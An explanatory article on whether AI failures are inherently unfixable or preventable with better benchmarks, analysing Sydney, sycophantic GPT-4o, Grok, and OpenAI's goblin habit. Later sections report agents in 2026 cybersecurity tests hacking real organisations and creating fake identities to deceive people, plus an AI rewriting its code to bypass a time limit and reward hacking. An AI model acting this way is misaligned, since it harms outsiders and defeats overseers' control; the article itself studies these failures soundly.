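# Whether AI failures are inherently unfixable or can be prevented with better benchmarks

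## What the dispute is about and what "unfixable" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its developers fit the program to an enormous amount of text and then train it further. Its behaviour comes from this process rather than from hand-written rules, so it is an example of a learned system. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer most ordinary questions well, but they also contradict themselves, disregard instructions and confidently produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes how its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all of them wrong.

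People explain such failures in two opposed ways. On the benchmark view, the failures were foreseeable, and better benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to measure models) would have prevented them. On the intrinsic view, every system that learns its behaviour from data will fail unpredictably, and no form of testing can change that. Much of the dispute is about what "unfixable" means. The word covers at least four claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others: that the number of failures will never reach zero, that nobody can predict which reply will be wrong, that no change to the model itself will fix the problem, and that tests are the wrong tool for fixing it.

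### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers cut a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model repeatedly assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the text so far. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, training lowers the sum of the penalties −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The penalty at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that token one chance in a hundred.

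That sum does not measure whether the text is true. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that pretraining teaches a model to produce a plausible continuation, and that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking. The quality of the training text matters too. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) contrasts the capital of Peru, which countless documents give correctly, with subjects on which the training text is thin, contradictory or wrong.

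Pretraining yields a program that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Developers also use automatic graders, such as scripts that check whether code runs. Gains in ability increasingly come from this later stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's summary of the International AI Safety Report, which is written by a panel of scientists chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

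Further training can reduce hallucination or add to it. Developers can teach a model to reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, or to look a fact up with a search tool. But raters prefer replies that agree with them, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this preference among the sources of hallucination. Duke's librarians recall that OpenAI had to tone down its GPT-4o model after critics complained of flattery. Further training gives the benchmark view some support because it pushes the model towards whatever its graders reward, and people choose the graders, whereas pretraining rewards only the imitation of text.

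### Why the same prompt gives different replies

A trained model computes a probability for each possible next token rather than retrieving a stored reply. The software running it usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1, they have roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always takes the most likely token. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, a different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the reply.

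Temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies in practice. *Why Does LLM-Based Software Feel Unpredictable?*, an essay by a developer of customer-service software ("LLM" stands for large language model), attributes this partly to how servers batch requests and route them through different parts of a model, which can change the output when two options are almost equally likely. But the developer thinks these effects are secondary and blames most of the trouble on prompts that leave things out. When GPT-4.1 was asked at low temperature to continue the sentence "The weather was...", five of six replies were set in early spring, though the prompt named no season, and one reply omitted the opening words that the others repeated. The user sees only the reply, not the assumptions the model made to fill gaps in the prompt.

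Variation of this kind makes informal testing unreliable. Gary Smith, an economist, asked Google's Gemini 3 for a picture of a possum with five labelled body parts. The labels were correct, and they were correct again a day later. Requests for six labels, or for a kangaroo, went badly, and Smith concluded that Google's staff had trained the model on the published possum question. Then he repeated the original request, and it failed too. The episode, which Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* recounts, is good evidence that one success proves little. But a handful of attempts is too few to show how often the model fails, or to justify the title's "inherently".

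### What a benchmark is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions with one right answer, programming jobs that a script checks, or conversations that people grade. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), explains that researchers run batteries of benchmarks on each new model to see whether it is better than earlier ones. Developers also use the scores to choose between versions of a model during training, to decide whether one is ready for release, and to advertise it afterwards.

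If a model gets 940 of 1,000 questions right, its failure rate on that benchmark is 6 per cent. That rate applies to real use only to the extent that the questions resemble what users ask. Researchers call a mismatch between the two a distribution shift. The questions themselves may also be flawed. The Stanford team examined thousands of benchmarks and estimated that about 5 per cent could have serious flaws.

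### The two views, strong and weak

The strongest form of the benchmark view is that every AI failure was foreseeable and that good enough tests would have prevented it. It is hard to find anyone who defends this. OpenAI comes closest, but only for hallucination. In its 2025 announcement, it describes "a straightforward fix", which is to rewrite the main scoreboards so that they penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. It also denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Yet in the same announcement it calls hallucination a fundamental challenge for all language models and says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent.

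The weak form claims only that better tests would have exposed some failures or lowered the failure rate. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues argue for something like this in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*. They say the field has many tests of what models can do at their best but lacks tests of whether models do even simple things consistently. They attribute this gap to researchers retiring benchmarks once models score near the top and blaming the remaining errors on faulty questions, so genuine failures may go unnoticed.

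Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, holds the strong form of the intrinsic view. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* sets out his case. It begins with the threats that Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot made to a user and concludes that safety tests can give only an illusion of safety because they sample a tiny subset of possible situations.

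Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, make an equally firm claim about hallucination, which they tie to the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce a next token, and that its probabilities reflect how words go together in text but carry no information about whether a statement is true. Where the training text is sparse, the model therefore fills the gap with a plausible invention. In their view, rewarding abstention only teaches the model another pattern of words, "I don't know", without giving it any internal basis for using that pattern at the right moment.

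The last step is the doubtful one. Ackermann and Emanuilov grant that a model can learn to produce "I don't know". Whether it does so at the right moments is an empirical question. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a signal that rises and falls with correctness, but it doesn't need to understand the world in some deeper sense. An imperfect signal will still let some falsehoods through, but that supports a weaker conclusion than Ackermann and Emanuilov's.

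The weak form of the intrinsic view is that failures will never disappear, though people can make them rarer and contain the damage. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), written with banks in mind, takes this view and presents its techniques as ways to manage a risk that will remain. Experience so far fits this view. Hallucinations have become less common, but methods of managing risk remain fallible, according to the press release for the International AI Safety Report in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

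The two weak forms are compatible, since one can believe that some failures will always remain and also that better tests would have prevented many of those that occurred. Readers who miss this can cite the same paper for opposite conclusions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is among the references in *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, an Illinois Tech library guide that tells students hallucinations are inevitable, yet OpenAI's announcement of the paper says they are not. Most of the contradiction disappears once one asks whether the model may decline to answer. A model that must answer every question will get some wrong, but it need never hallucinate if it may decline, although a model that always declined would be useless.

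### Gary Marcus and the fault in the architecture

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, takes a position between the two camps. He attributes the failures to present architectures and thinks other designs could do better. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) write that purely neural models have "perhaps fundamentally irreparable" limitations. They propose neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit rules, logic or databases. For example, a chatbot working alone may give the wrong distance between Chicago and Tokyo, but an extension can translate the question into a query for Wolfram Alpha, a calculating engine, which looks up the answer. Belle and Marcus think such hybrids are probably necessary for trustworthy AI but not sufficient.

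Marcus restated the position in November 2026, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing and gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a symbolic system in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Marcus argued that such checking is straightforward in mathematics but hard to achieve elsewhere, so current AI is still not trustworthy enough for many applications. Nine days earlier, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) had conceded that some future AI may be better. The objection is therefore to the current stage of engineering, though Marcus does not expect benchmarks to bring the improvement. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi,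 Capraro and Marcus describe high benchmark scores as often gameable and distinguish them from real-world flexibility.

Belle and Marcus list six limitations of neural networks, including poor performance when conditions differ from the training data. They attribute this one to neural networks "and almost all other statistical models" that learn a distribution from data. The fault therefore lies in learning from data, as the intrinsic view claims, and not specifically in the neural architecture. A hybrid system does not wholly escape it, because the learned part still has to read the question, and if it misreads the question, even a flawless calculator will answer the wrong one. Marcus is right that engineers can design some failures out, but the hybrid moves the others to the step where the system interprets language.

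### Spins, takings and bridges

A failure rate can be steady even when no one can predict the individual failures. Roulette is an example. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a bet on red wins on 18 of them, so the casino has a 48.6 per cent chance of losing any one spin. Nobody can say which spins it will lose. Over a million bets of $10 each, however, the casino expects to take about $270,000, with a standard deviation of about $10,000, so its takings will fall between $250,000 and $290,000 in about 95 of 100 such runs.

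The same holds for some software built on language models. The essay on unpredictable software describes a system in which the model had to copy a command string exactly for a button to appear on the customer's screen. The model made up a command in roughly one reply in a hundred, or perhaps one in a thousand with GPT-4.1. At the lower rate, a firm sending 10,000 such replies a day should expect about ten missing buttons, but it cannot predict which customers will be affected. Some researchers try to predict individual failures. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests "assessors", programs that predict whether a given model will fail on a given prompt, and scores each pairing of model and assessor by the share of prompts it must reject to keep errors below a chosen tolerance.

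Predicting that some failure will occur is different from predicting which one, a distinction easily confused with the one between rates and instances. The casino knows every way a spin can end, but developers of language models have no such list of possible failures. They can therefore be quite sure that a new model will fail somehow without having thought of the particular failure that makes the news. Being sure of this also doesn't tell them how often failures will occur.

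Casinos also have advantages that developers lack. The wheel stays the same, the spins are independent, and a table limit caps the loss on each. AI developers face new kinds of request all the time, copies of one model tend to fail together on the same prompt, and a single bad reply about a drug dose can do more harm than a thousand good replies do good. The casino comparison therefore supports the optimists only where use is stable and the damage from one failure is small.

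Something that can fail can still be certified as safe enough for a particular use. Every bridge can fail, but engineers certify bridges for stated loads, with a margin of safety, and inspectors return to look for cracks. Bridges are easier to certify than language models, though, because a bridge that carries forty tonnes will carry twenty, and known physics covers the loads that nobody tried. Success on hard tasks does not guarantee that a language model will succeed on easy ones. heise online reports that models excel in complex contexts and fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. The essay on unpredictable software compares them to metal floor grating, which feels solid under a human shoe but lets a small dog's paw slip through. Certifying a model must therefore rely more on broad sampling of actual use and on external safeguards that catch its errors.

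The software around the model often makes up most of an AI product. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) likens a model to an expert in a locked room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The "harness" is the ordinary program on the other side that reads each slip, carries out the request and controls what information goes back in. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant Claude Code in March 2026, the harness ran to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop. A fault that can't be fixed in the model may therefore be fixable in the deployed system. Ackermann and Emanuilov make this argument about hallucination. Their "Licensing Oracle" is an outside program that checks a model's factual claims against a structured store of facts and blocks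 any that fail. In their tests it stopped every false answer, but it works only on subjects for which somebody has built such a store.

"Better benchmarks" can mean tests that detect faults in a model or tests that change how developers build later ones. A test that only detects a fault prevents nothing until someone delays the release or retrains the model. OpenAI argues that good tests for hallucination already exist but have little effect, because hundreds of other tests reward guessing and developers build models to do well on those. A benchmark that shapes training has more influence, but once developers train towards it, a high score becomes weaker evidence of how the model will handle prompts outside the test. Smith suspected this had happened with the possum.

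### A slip that both sides make

Even if every benchmark misses some failure, it does not follow that some failure is missed by every benchmark, though this inference often passes for the intrinsic view. Each benchmark may miss a different failure. A set of history questions will not reveal bad arithmetic and a set of sums will not reveal bad history, but using both sets will reveal both faults.

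Pooling the two sets only makes a larger benchmark with gaps of its own, but it doesn't follow that there is a failure no benchmark could detect. Suppose that the possible prompts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, that the model always fails on infinitely many of them, and that a benchmark is any finite list of prompts. Every benchmark then misses some failure, however many lists a developer pools. But each failure shows up on every list that includes its prompt, so a failure at prompt 5,012 is detected by any benchmark containing prompt 5,012. The premise therefore establishes that no finite benchmark can certify such a model as free of failure, but not that any particular failure was beyond testing. Establishing that takes a further argument about a failure whose trigger nobody can reproduce before release, which Arvan tries to supply.

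Defenders of the benchmark view make the same mistake in reverse. After any embarrassing incident, somebody can write a test that would have caught it, but it does not follow that a single benchmark could catch every failure. Before release, the developer has no incident to work from and no way to tell which of endlessly many possible tests will matter.

### Foreseeable, detectable, preventable

The benchmark view conflates three ideas. A failure is foreseeable if an informed person could have expected it, at least in kind. It is detectable if a practical test would have revealed it before release, and preventable if someone could have stopped it, or the harm, without giving up too much. Cases from the essay on unpredictable software show that these ideas are distinct.

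One of its author's products used a model to pick the best three of twenty search results, and it had worked for months with many customers before a German university adopted it. When a student asked for the application deadline, GPT-3.5 consistently chose entries about biomedical degrees over the general answer. The author's explanation is that five or six of the twenty results happened to mention biomedicine, so the model treated the whole university as a biomedical one. A single test with a lopsided set of results would easily have detected the failure, but nobody wrote one because nobody foresaw the problem. Preventing it turned out to be simple, since models from GPT-4.1 onwards did not make the mistake.

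The made-up commands were hard to detect. Once the developers had seen the fault, they expected it, but at a rate of one reply in a thousand, a trial of 100 replies will miss it nine times out of ten. They told the model not to invent commands and thought they had fixed the problem, but it returned. They finally fixed it by stating plainly in the prompt that the next program has no intelligence and matches strings character by character.

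A British car company's chatbot is the opposite case. When asked for the dealer nearest to Reading, it sometimes named one and sometimes only gave a link to a search page. The developers knew about the inconsistency. They could build a proper connection to the dealer database or live with the fault, and a benchmark would not have settled the choice because it depended on the cost of the work.

Failures can even be prevented without being predicted. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. The count works without anyone predicting which surgeon will leave a clamp behind. In the same way, a few lines of code that reject any command missing from the database would protect the customer's button, whatever command the model generated.

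## Whether well-known chatbot failures could have been foreseen

Four questions help apply the distinction between foreseeable, detectable and preventable failures to a real incident. Had anyone described this type of failure before release? Did a test for it exist, or could the developer have built one with little effort? Would the developer have run that test on the version and settings that shipped? Would a bad score have stopped the release? A better benchmark would have prevented the incident only if all four answers are yes. If nobody had imagined the failure, or no practical test could have found it, the incident is evidence for the intrinsic view. But if the company tested the wrong version, or saw a bad result and shipped anyway, the incident doesn't support that view, because the people running the release were at fault.

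### Microsoft's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days, some users published conversations in which the chatbot turned hostile or strange. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, recounts the most famous conversation, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and told him he was not happily married.

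Microsoft blamed long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, it wrote that the model could lose track of which question it was answering after 15 or more, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. The design makes both plausible. Microsoft's account of its safety work, *The new Bing* (2023), explains that with each new prompt the model also receives the recent conversation, the search results and Microsoft's standing instructions. As a quarrel goes on, it makes up more of the text the model has to continue. Microsoft therefore capped sessions at five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user at 50 turns a day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. It soon began to raise these limits, first to six and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

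In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. A much closer precedent came from Microsoft's own trial in India of Sydney, which the company confirmed was a forerunner of the new Bing. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. In Gupta's transcript, Gupta threatens to report the chatbot, and it replies that nobody will listen and that Gupta is "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the transcript was authentic. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, recognised in the thread the same behaviour that made the news in February 2023. Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, pointed to another complaint, from 5 December.

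The complaints seem not to have reached anyone who could act on them. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reports that the support agent on the forum had to ask whether the post was about Bing. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, tweeted that the company had received no such complaints in a year of running Sydney in several markets, but he later conceded that his team had missed some.

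Microsoft had tested the product extensively. In the late summer of 2022, its specialists began working with OpenAI to attack GPT-4 with the safeguards off and find out what harm it could do. Other teams attacked the Bing chatbot itself or looked for weaknesses without posing as malicious users. Microsoft also built a pipeline in which one program simulated the user, following templates for conversations likely to go wrong, and GPT-4 labelled the transcripts. The pipeline measured harmful content, attempts to get round the chatbot's rules, and statements that the search results did not support. A reader posted a longer version of Parakhin's message beneath Marcus's newsletter, in which Parakhin said the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). The chatbot's sulking and declarations of love did not fit well into any of those categories.

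Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept for a fault that appeared after about 15 questions, since a tester could have typed 30 in an afternoon. Even undirected testing would probably have produced a long enough chat. By Microsoft's figures, about 1 per cent of chats ran to 50 messages or more, so a trial of 300 chats of realistic length would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that long. The first-week post contains a better excuse. Microsoft had tested a search tool and had not fully envisioned that people would use it for entertainment, some of them for two hours at a time. But Gupta's argument about a robot had already shown the chatbot being used for something other than search some eleven weeks before the launch.

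Accounts differ on whether the Indian trial used the model that shipped. In February 2023 Microsoft said that the trial used "earlier models". According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, the New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself on Indian users, which Microsoft first denied and then confirmed. The confirmation does not establish which model insulted Gupta. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had an example of the fault in something close to the finished product, but if it was an older model, engineers could reasonably have hoped that the new one would behave better.

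A bad score would probably not have stopped the launch. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready* relates a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing its technology into Bing without more training, and that Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft wrote in a statement of its safety policies that it and OpenAI had set up the procedures of a joint safety board in 2021 to review models before release, and that the board's process had covered GPT-4. But Madhyamam, again following the New Yorker, reports that the Indian trial bypassed this board. The two press accounts depend on what insiders told journalists afterwards, but both describe Microsoft as being in a hurry.

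Arvan, the philosopher who holds the strong intrinsic view, cites Sydney in Scientific American as the first in a series of failures. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot threatened to hunt a user down with an army of drones, and Google's Gemini told another user to die. These later failures are evidence against assuming that developers can eliminate a type of failure once they know about it. But Sydney's failure was still detectable, because Microsoft's own users had already detected it.

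### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI ran a wide range of checks on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and most results were favourable. The update turned out to be sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval, especially through flattery and agreement, at the expense of better answers. The update also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), details what the tests had found.

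Sycophancy was already a well-known failure. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) included questions that measure whether a model repeats a user's stated opinions back to them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants and showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

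Before the release, OpenAI tested the candidate model on questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and experienced staff spent time talking to the model. A small number of ordinary users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Results on the test questions generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

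The A/B test was misleading because it measured users' approval of the replies, which sycophancy tends to increase. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The test therefore relied on a signal that had helped to cause the problem, and a larger test of the same kind would have strengthened the case for releasing the model.

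A dedicated sycophancy test would have taken little work. OpenAI could have sent a few hundred messages from angry, boastful or anxious users to the old and new versions and compared the replies. The questions from 2022 would not have been enough, because a model can resist echoing a user's politics and still encourage the same user to act rashly in anger. OpenAI's practice was to try changes separately, combine them and then evaluate the combined version, so the test would have covered the combination, which seems to have caused the fault.

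OpenAI released the update despite a vague warning from its testers because its measurements were favourable. A bad score on a sycophancy test might have changed that decision, but at the time OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. It would presumably have treated a sycophancy test the same way. OpenAI committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to hold a model back only after it withdrew the update.

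### Grok's offensive posts

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of offensive replies and began calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to surrounding code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, introduced old instructions that were no longer supposed to be used. The update was live for 16 hours. According to a copy of xAI's statement on *Groks instructies*, a partly Dutch web page, it left Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI added that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

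Journalists traced the trouble to a slightly earlier change. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a weekend update that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on Tuesday 8 July. That morning, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described complaints about another new instruction, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The accounts could both be right, since xAI may have deliberately changed the instructions over the weekend and then accidentally revived old ones on Monday night. Developers need to test whatever goes live to catch that sort of accident, and to try out deliberate instructions beforehand to see how the chatbot responds.

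Grok's failure had an obvious precedent in Tay, which had posted bigotry on X when the network was still called Twitter. xAI could also have easily tested the updated system by giving it a few hundred real posts, including extremist ones, and reading its replies before it published any. An ordinary benchmark would have missed the fault, because developers usually run benchmarks on the model, and by xAI's account the fault was in the harness around it. xAI's statement refers to standard steps it takes before releasing changes to Grok. Those steps either did not cover an update to the surrounding code or failed to catch its effect.

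xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot and said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, so it clearly found the replies unacceptable once they were public. Whether a milder result in a private test would have stopped the update is harder to say, given that the company had just told Grok to be less shy of political incorrectness. The episode gives the intrinsic view little support in any case. Companies shipped the wrong configuration file long before there were language models, although a conventional program seldom responds to one by naming itself after Hitler.

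### ChatGPT's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which nobody had thought to test for. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly over-familiar, so OpenAI examined its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

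The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per reply as the rest. During training, a reward meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style had favoured replies with creature words over other replies to the same task in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy setting because some model-generated replies containing it were used as examples in later training, and models trained on them produced it more readily.

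No one had predicted the goblins specifically, but researchers had long predicted that models would pick up unintended habits from imperfect rewards, a problem known as specification gaming. The forum post *The goblins are the paperclips* says OpenAI's account confirms that prediction in a leading developer's own product.

OpenAI could have tested for unexpected changes in wording without anyone thinking of goblins, by comparing how often each word appeared in the old and new models' replies and listing the words that had risen sharply. But if a developer compares 50,000 words and flags any increase that chance alone would produce once in a thousand times, about 50 words will make the list by chance, along with others that changed for good reasons. Somebody then has to decide that "goblin" deserves attention, and in November OpenAI saw the figure and decided that it did not. The forum post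 adds that a habit which shows up in a single noun is unusually easy to find. A change in how a model frames ambiguous questions, or in how often it uses its tools, would not show up in a word count.

OpenAI did catch the habit when testing GPT-5.5. The model had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, immediately noticed the goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them and did not hold the model back, which was sensible for something so harmless. The mechanism is more worrying, because a reward intended for one setting changed the model's behaviour in others. The next habit to spread this way may be serious and hard to notice.

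### Unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026 the failures occurred during testing itself. Developers and outside evaluators were giving cybersecurity exercises to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and some agents acted against real organisations that had no part in the exercises. In July OpenAI confirmed that models in an internal evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Mobile Europe reports that agents in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs took a total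 of 19 actions that went beyond what the testers intended. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in AI models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour and vows to track it more closely* (2026).

Some commentators blame badly built tests. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, argues that the incidents reveal flaws in evaluation, not rogue models, and traces three of four cases to a single evaluator. One of OpenAI's disclosures fits this reading well. Its testing partner, Irregular, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real web domain. A model that attacks the target under those conditions may just be doing the exercise. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*,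 similarly concludes that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents in the Hugging Face case. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the British institute had given its agents internet access on purpose and switched off some safeguards, and that Anthropic described the conditions as "deliberately permissive".

Others attribute the failures to a disposition in the models. Mint's opinion article *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* calls the incident reward hacking rather than rebellion, because the models pursued the test's goal by a route that its designers had not anticipated. In CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents in the British tests created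 fake online identities to try to deceive people. Open internet access explains how the agents could reach real people, but not why they tried to deceive them. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This hints at a difference between the models, but comparing their failure rates would require the number of runs per model.

Both readings can be true, because a faulty set-up lets an action reach outsiders and a disposition makes the action likely once it is possible. The incident rates fit a mixture of the two. Anthropic's three incidents occurred at a rate of one in 47,000 runs, in environments that should have been sealed, while the British institute's ten occurred at a rate of one in twelve, in runs with open access. The kinds of test also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of access alone, but one run in twelve is far too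 many to dismiss as a freak occurrence. The main question is what the agents had grounds to treat as real, and Axios reports that the institute's researchers do not yet know. They could find out more by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy, with explicit limits and clear signs that the outsiders are real people, although a model may recognise even this as a test and behave accordingly.

Researchers had seen milder versions before. Arvan notes that in 2024 Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" rewrote its own code to get around a time limit its experimenters had set. Evaluators can also easily check whether a test environment is sealed, and they can search the records of past runs. Anthropic found its April incident only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Testing the disposition itself would take more work, and these runs are a poor substitute, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say the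 conditions did not represent ordinary use of their products.

### The hindsight objection

All of these answers were given after the failures happened. Once a failure is known, people search for anyone who mentioned it beforehand, and they usually find somebody. Nobody keeps a list of the warnings that didn't come true. Suppose critics issue 200 separate warnings about a new model and five come true. Afterwards, the developer looks negligent in all five cases. But a developer who had read all 200 warnings beforehand would have known only that each had about a one in 40 chance of being right.

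Vague warnings are especially easy to prove right. Matsakis excuses Microsoft's executives for missing a few forum posts but argues that they should have known that chatbots misbehave when users provoke them. That was true of every chatbot at the time, and knowing it would not have led Microsoft to look at the fifteenth question in particular. Parakhin was wrong that nobody had complained, but a few complaints from a year of use in several countries are a weak signal. The 175 per cent rise in the use of "goblin" now looks like a clear warning, but in November 2025 it was one of several verbal tics.

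The objection is much weaker when a warning was specific and dated. Gupta named the product and quoted its behaviour in a complaint that appeared on Microsoft's own website eleven weeks before the launch, so nobody had to reinterpret it later to make it fit. OpenAI's expert testers also had doubts before release, but "slightly off" could have meant many things, and OpenAI did not describe those doubts as a sign of a blind spot in its tests until May, after the rollback.

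Even an unlikely warning is worth checking whenever the probability that it is right, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking it. If a tester needs two hours to try to reproduce each of the 200 hypothetical warnings, the whole list takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work, and could uncover all five real faults. That is a small effort for a product with millions of users. Postponing the launch by a month for each warning would delay it by nearly 17 years. Saying that a failure was obvious only in hindsight is therefore a poor defence for a company that never ran a quick test, but a much better one for a company that declined to delay a release over a hunch.

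Famous incidents are also a sample biased towards the intrinsic view, because a fault that testers find and engineers repair before release causes no scandal. Microsoft, for example, used its red teams' findings in Bing's safeguards before release. A list of well-known failures can show whether particular ones were avoidable, but not what share of all failures testing prevents. In the table below, "described" refers to the type of failure, not to its exact form.

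| Incident | Described before release? | Did a test exist, or was one cheap to build? | Would it have run on what shipped? | Would a bad score have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, February 2023 | Yes, in complaints from November 2022 | Cheap: chats of 15 or more questions | Uncertain: accounts differ on which model the Indian trial used | Probably not: Microsoft reportedly went ahead against OpenAI's advice |
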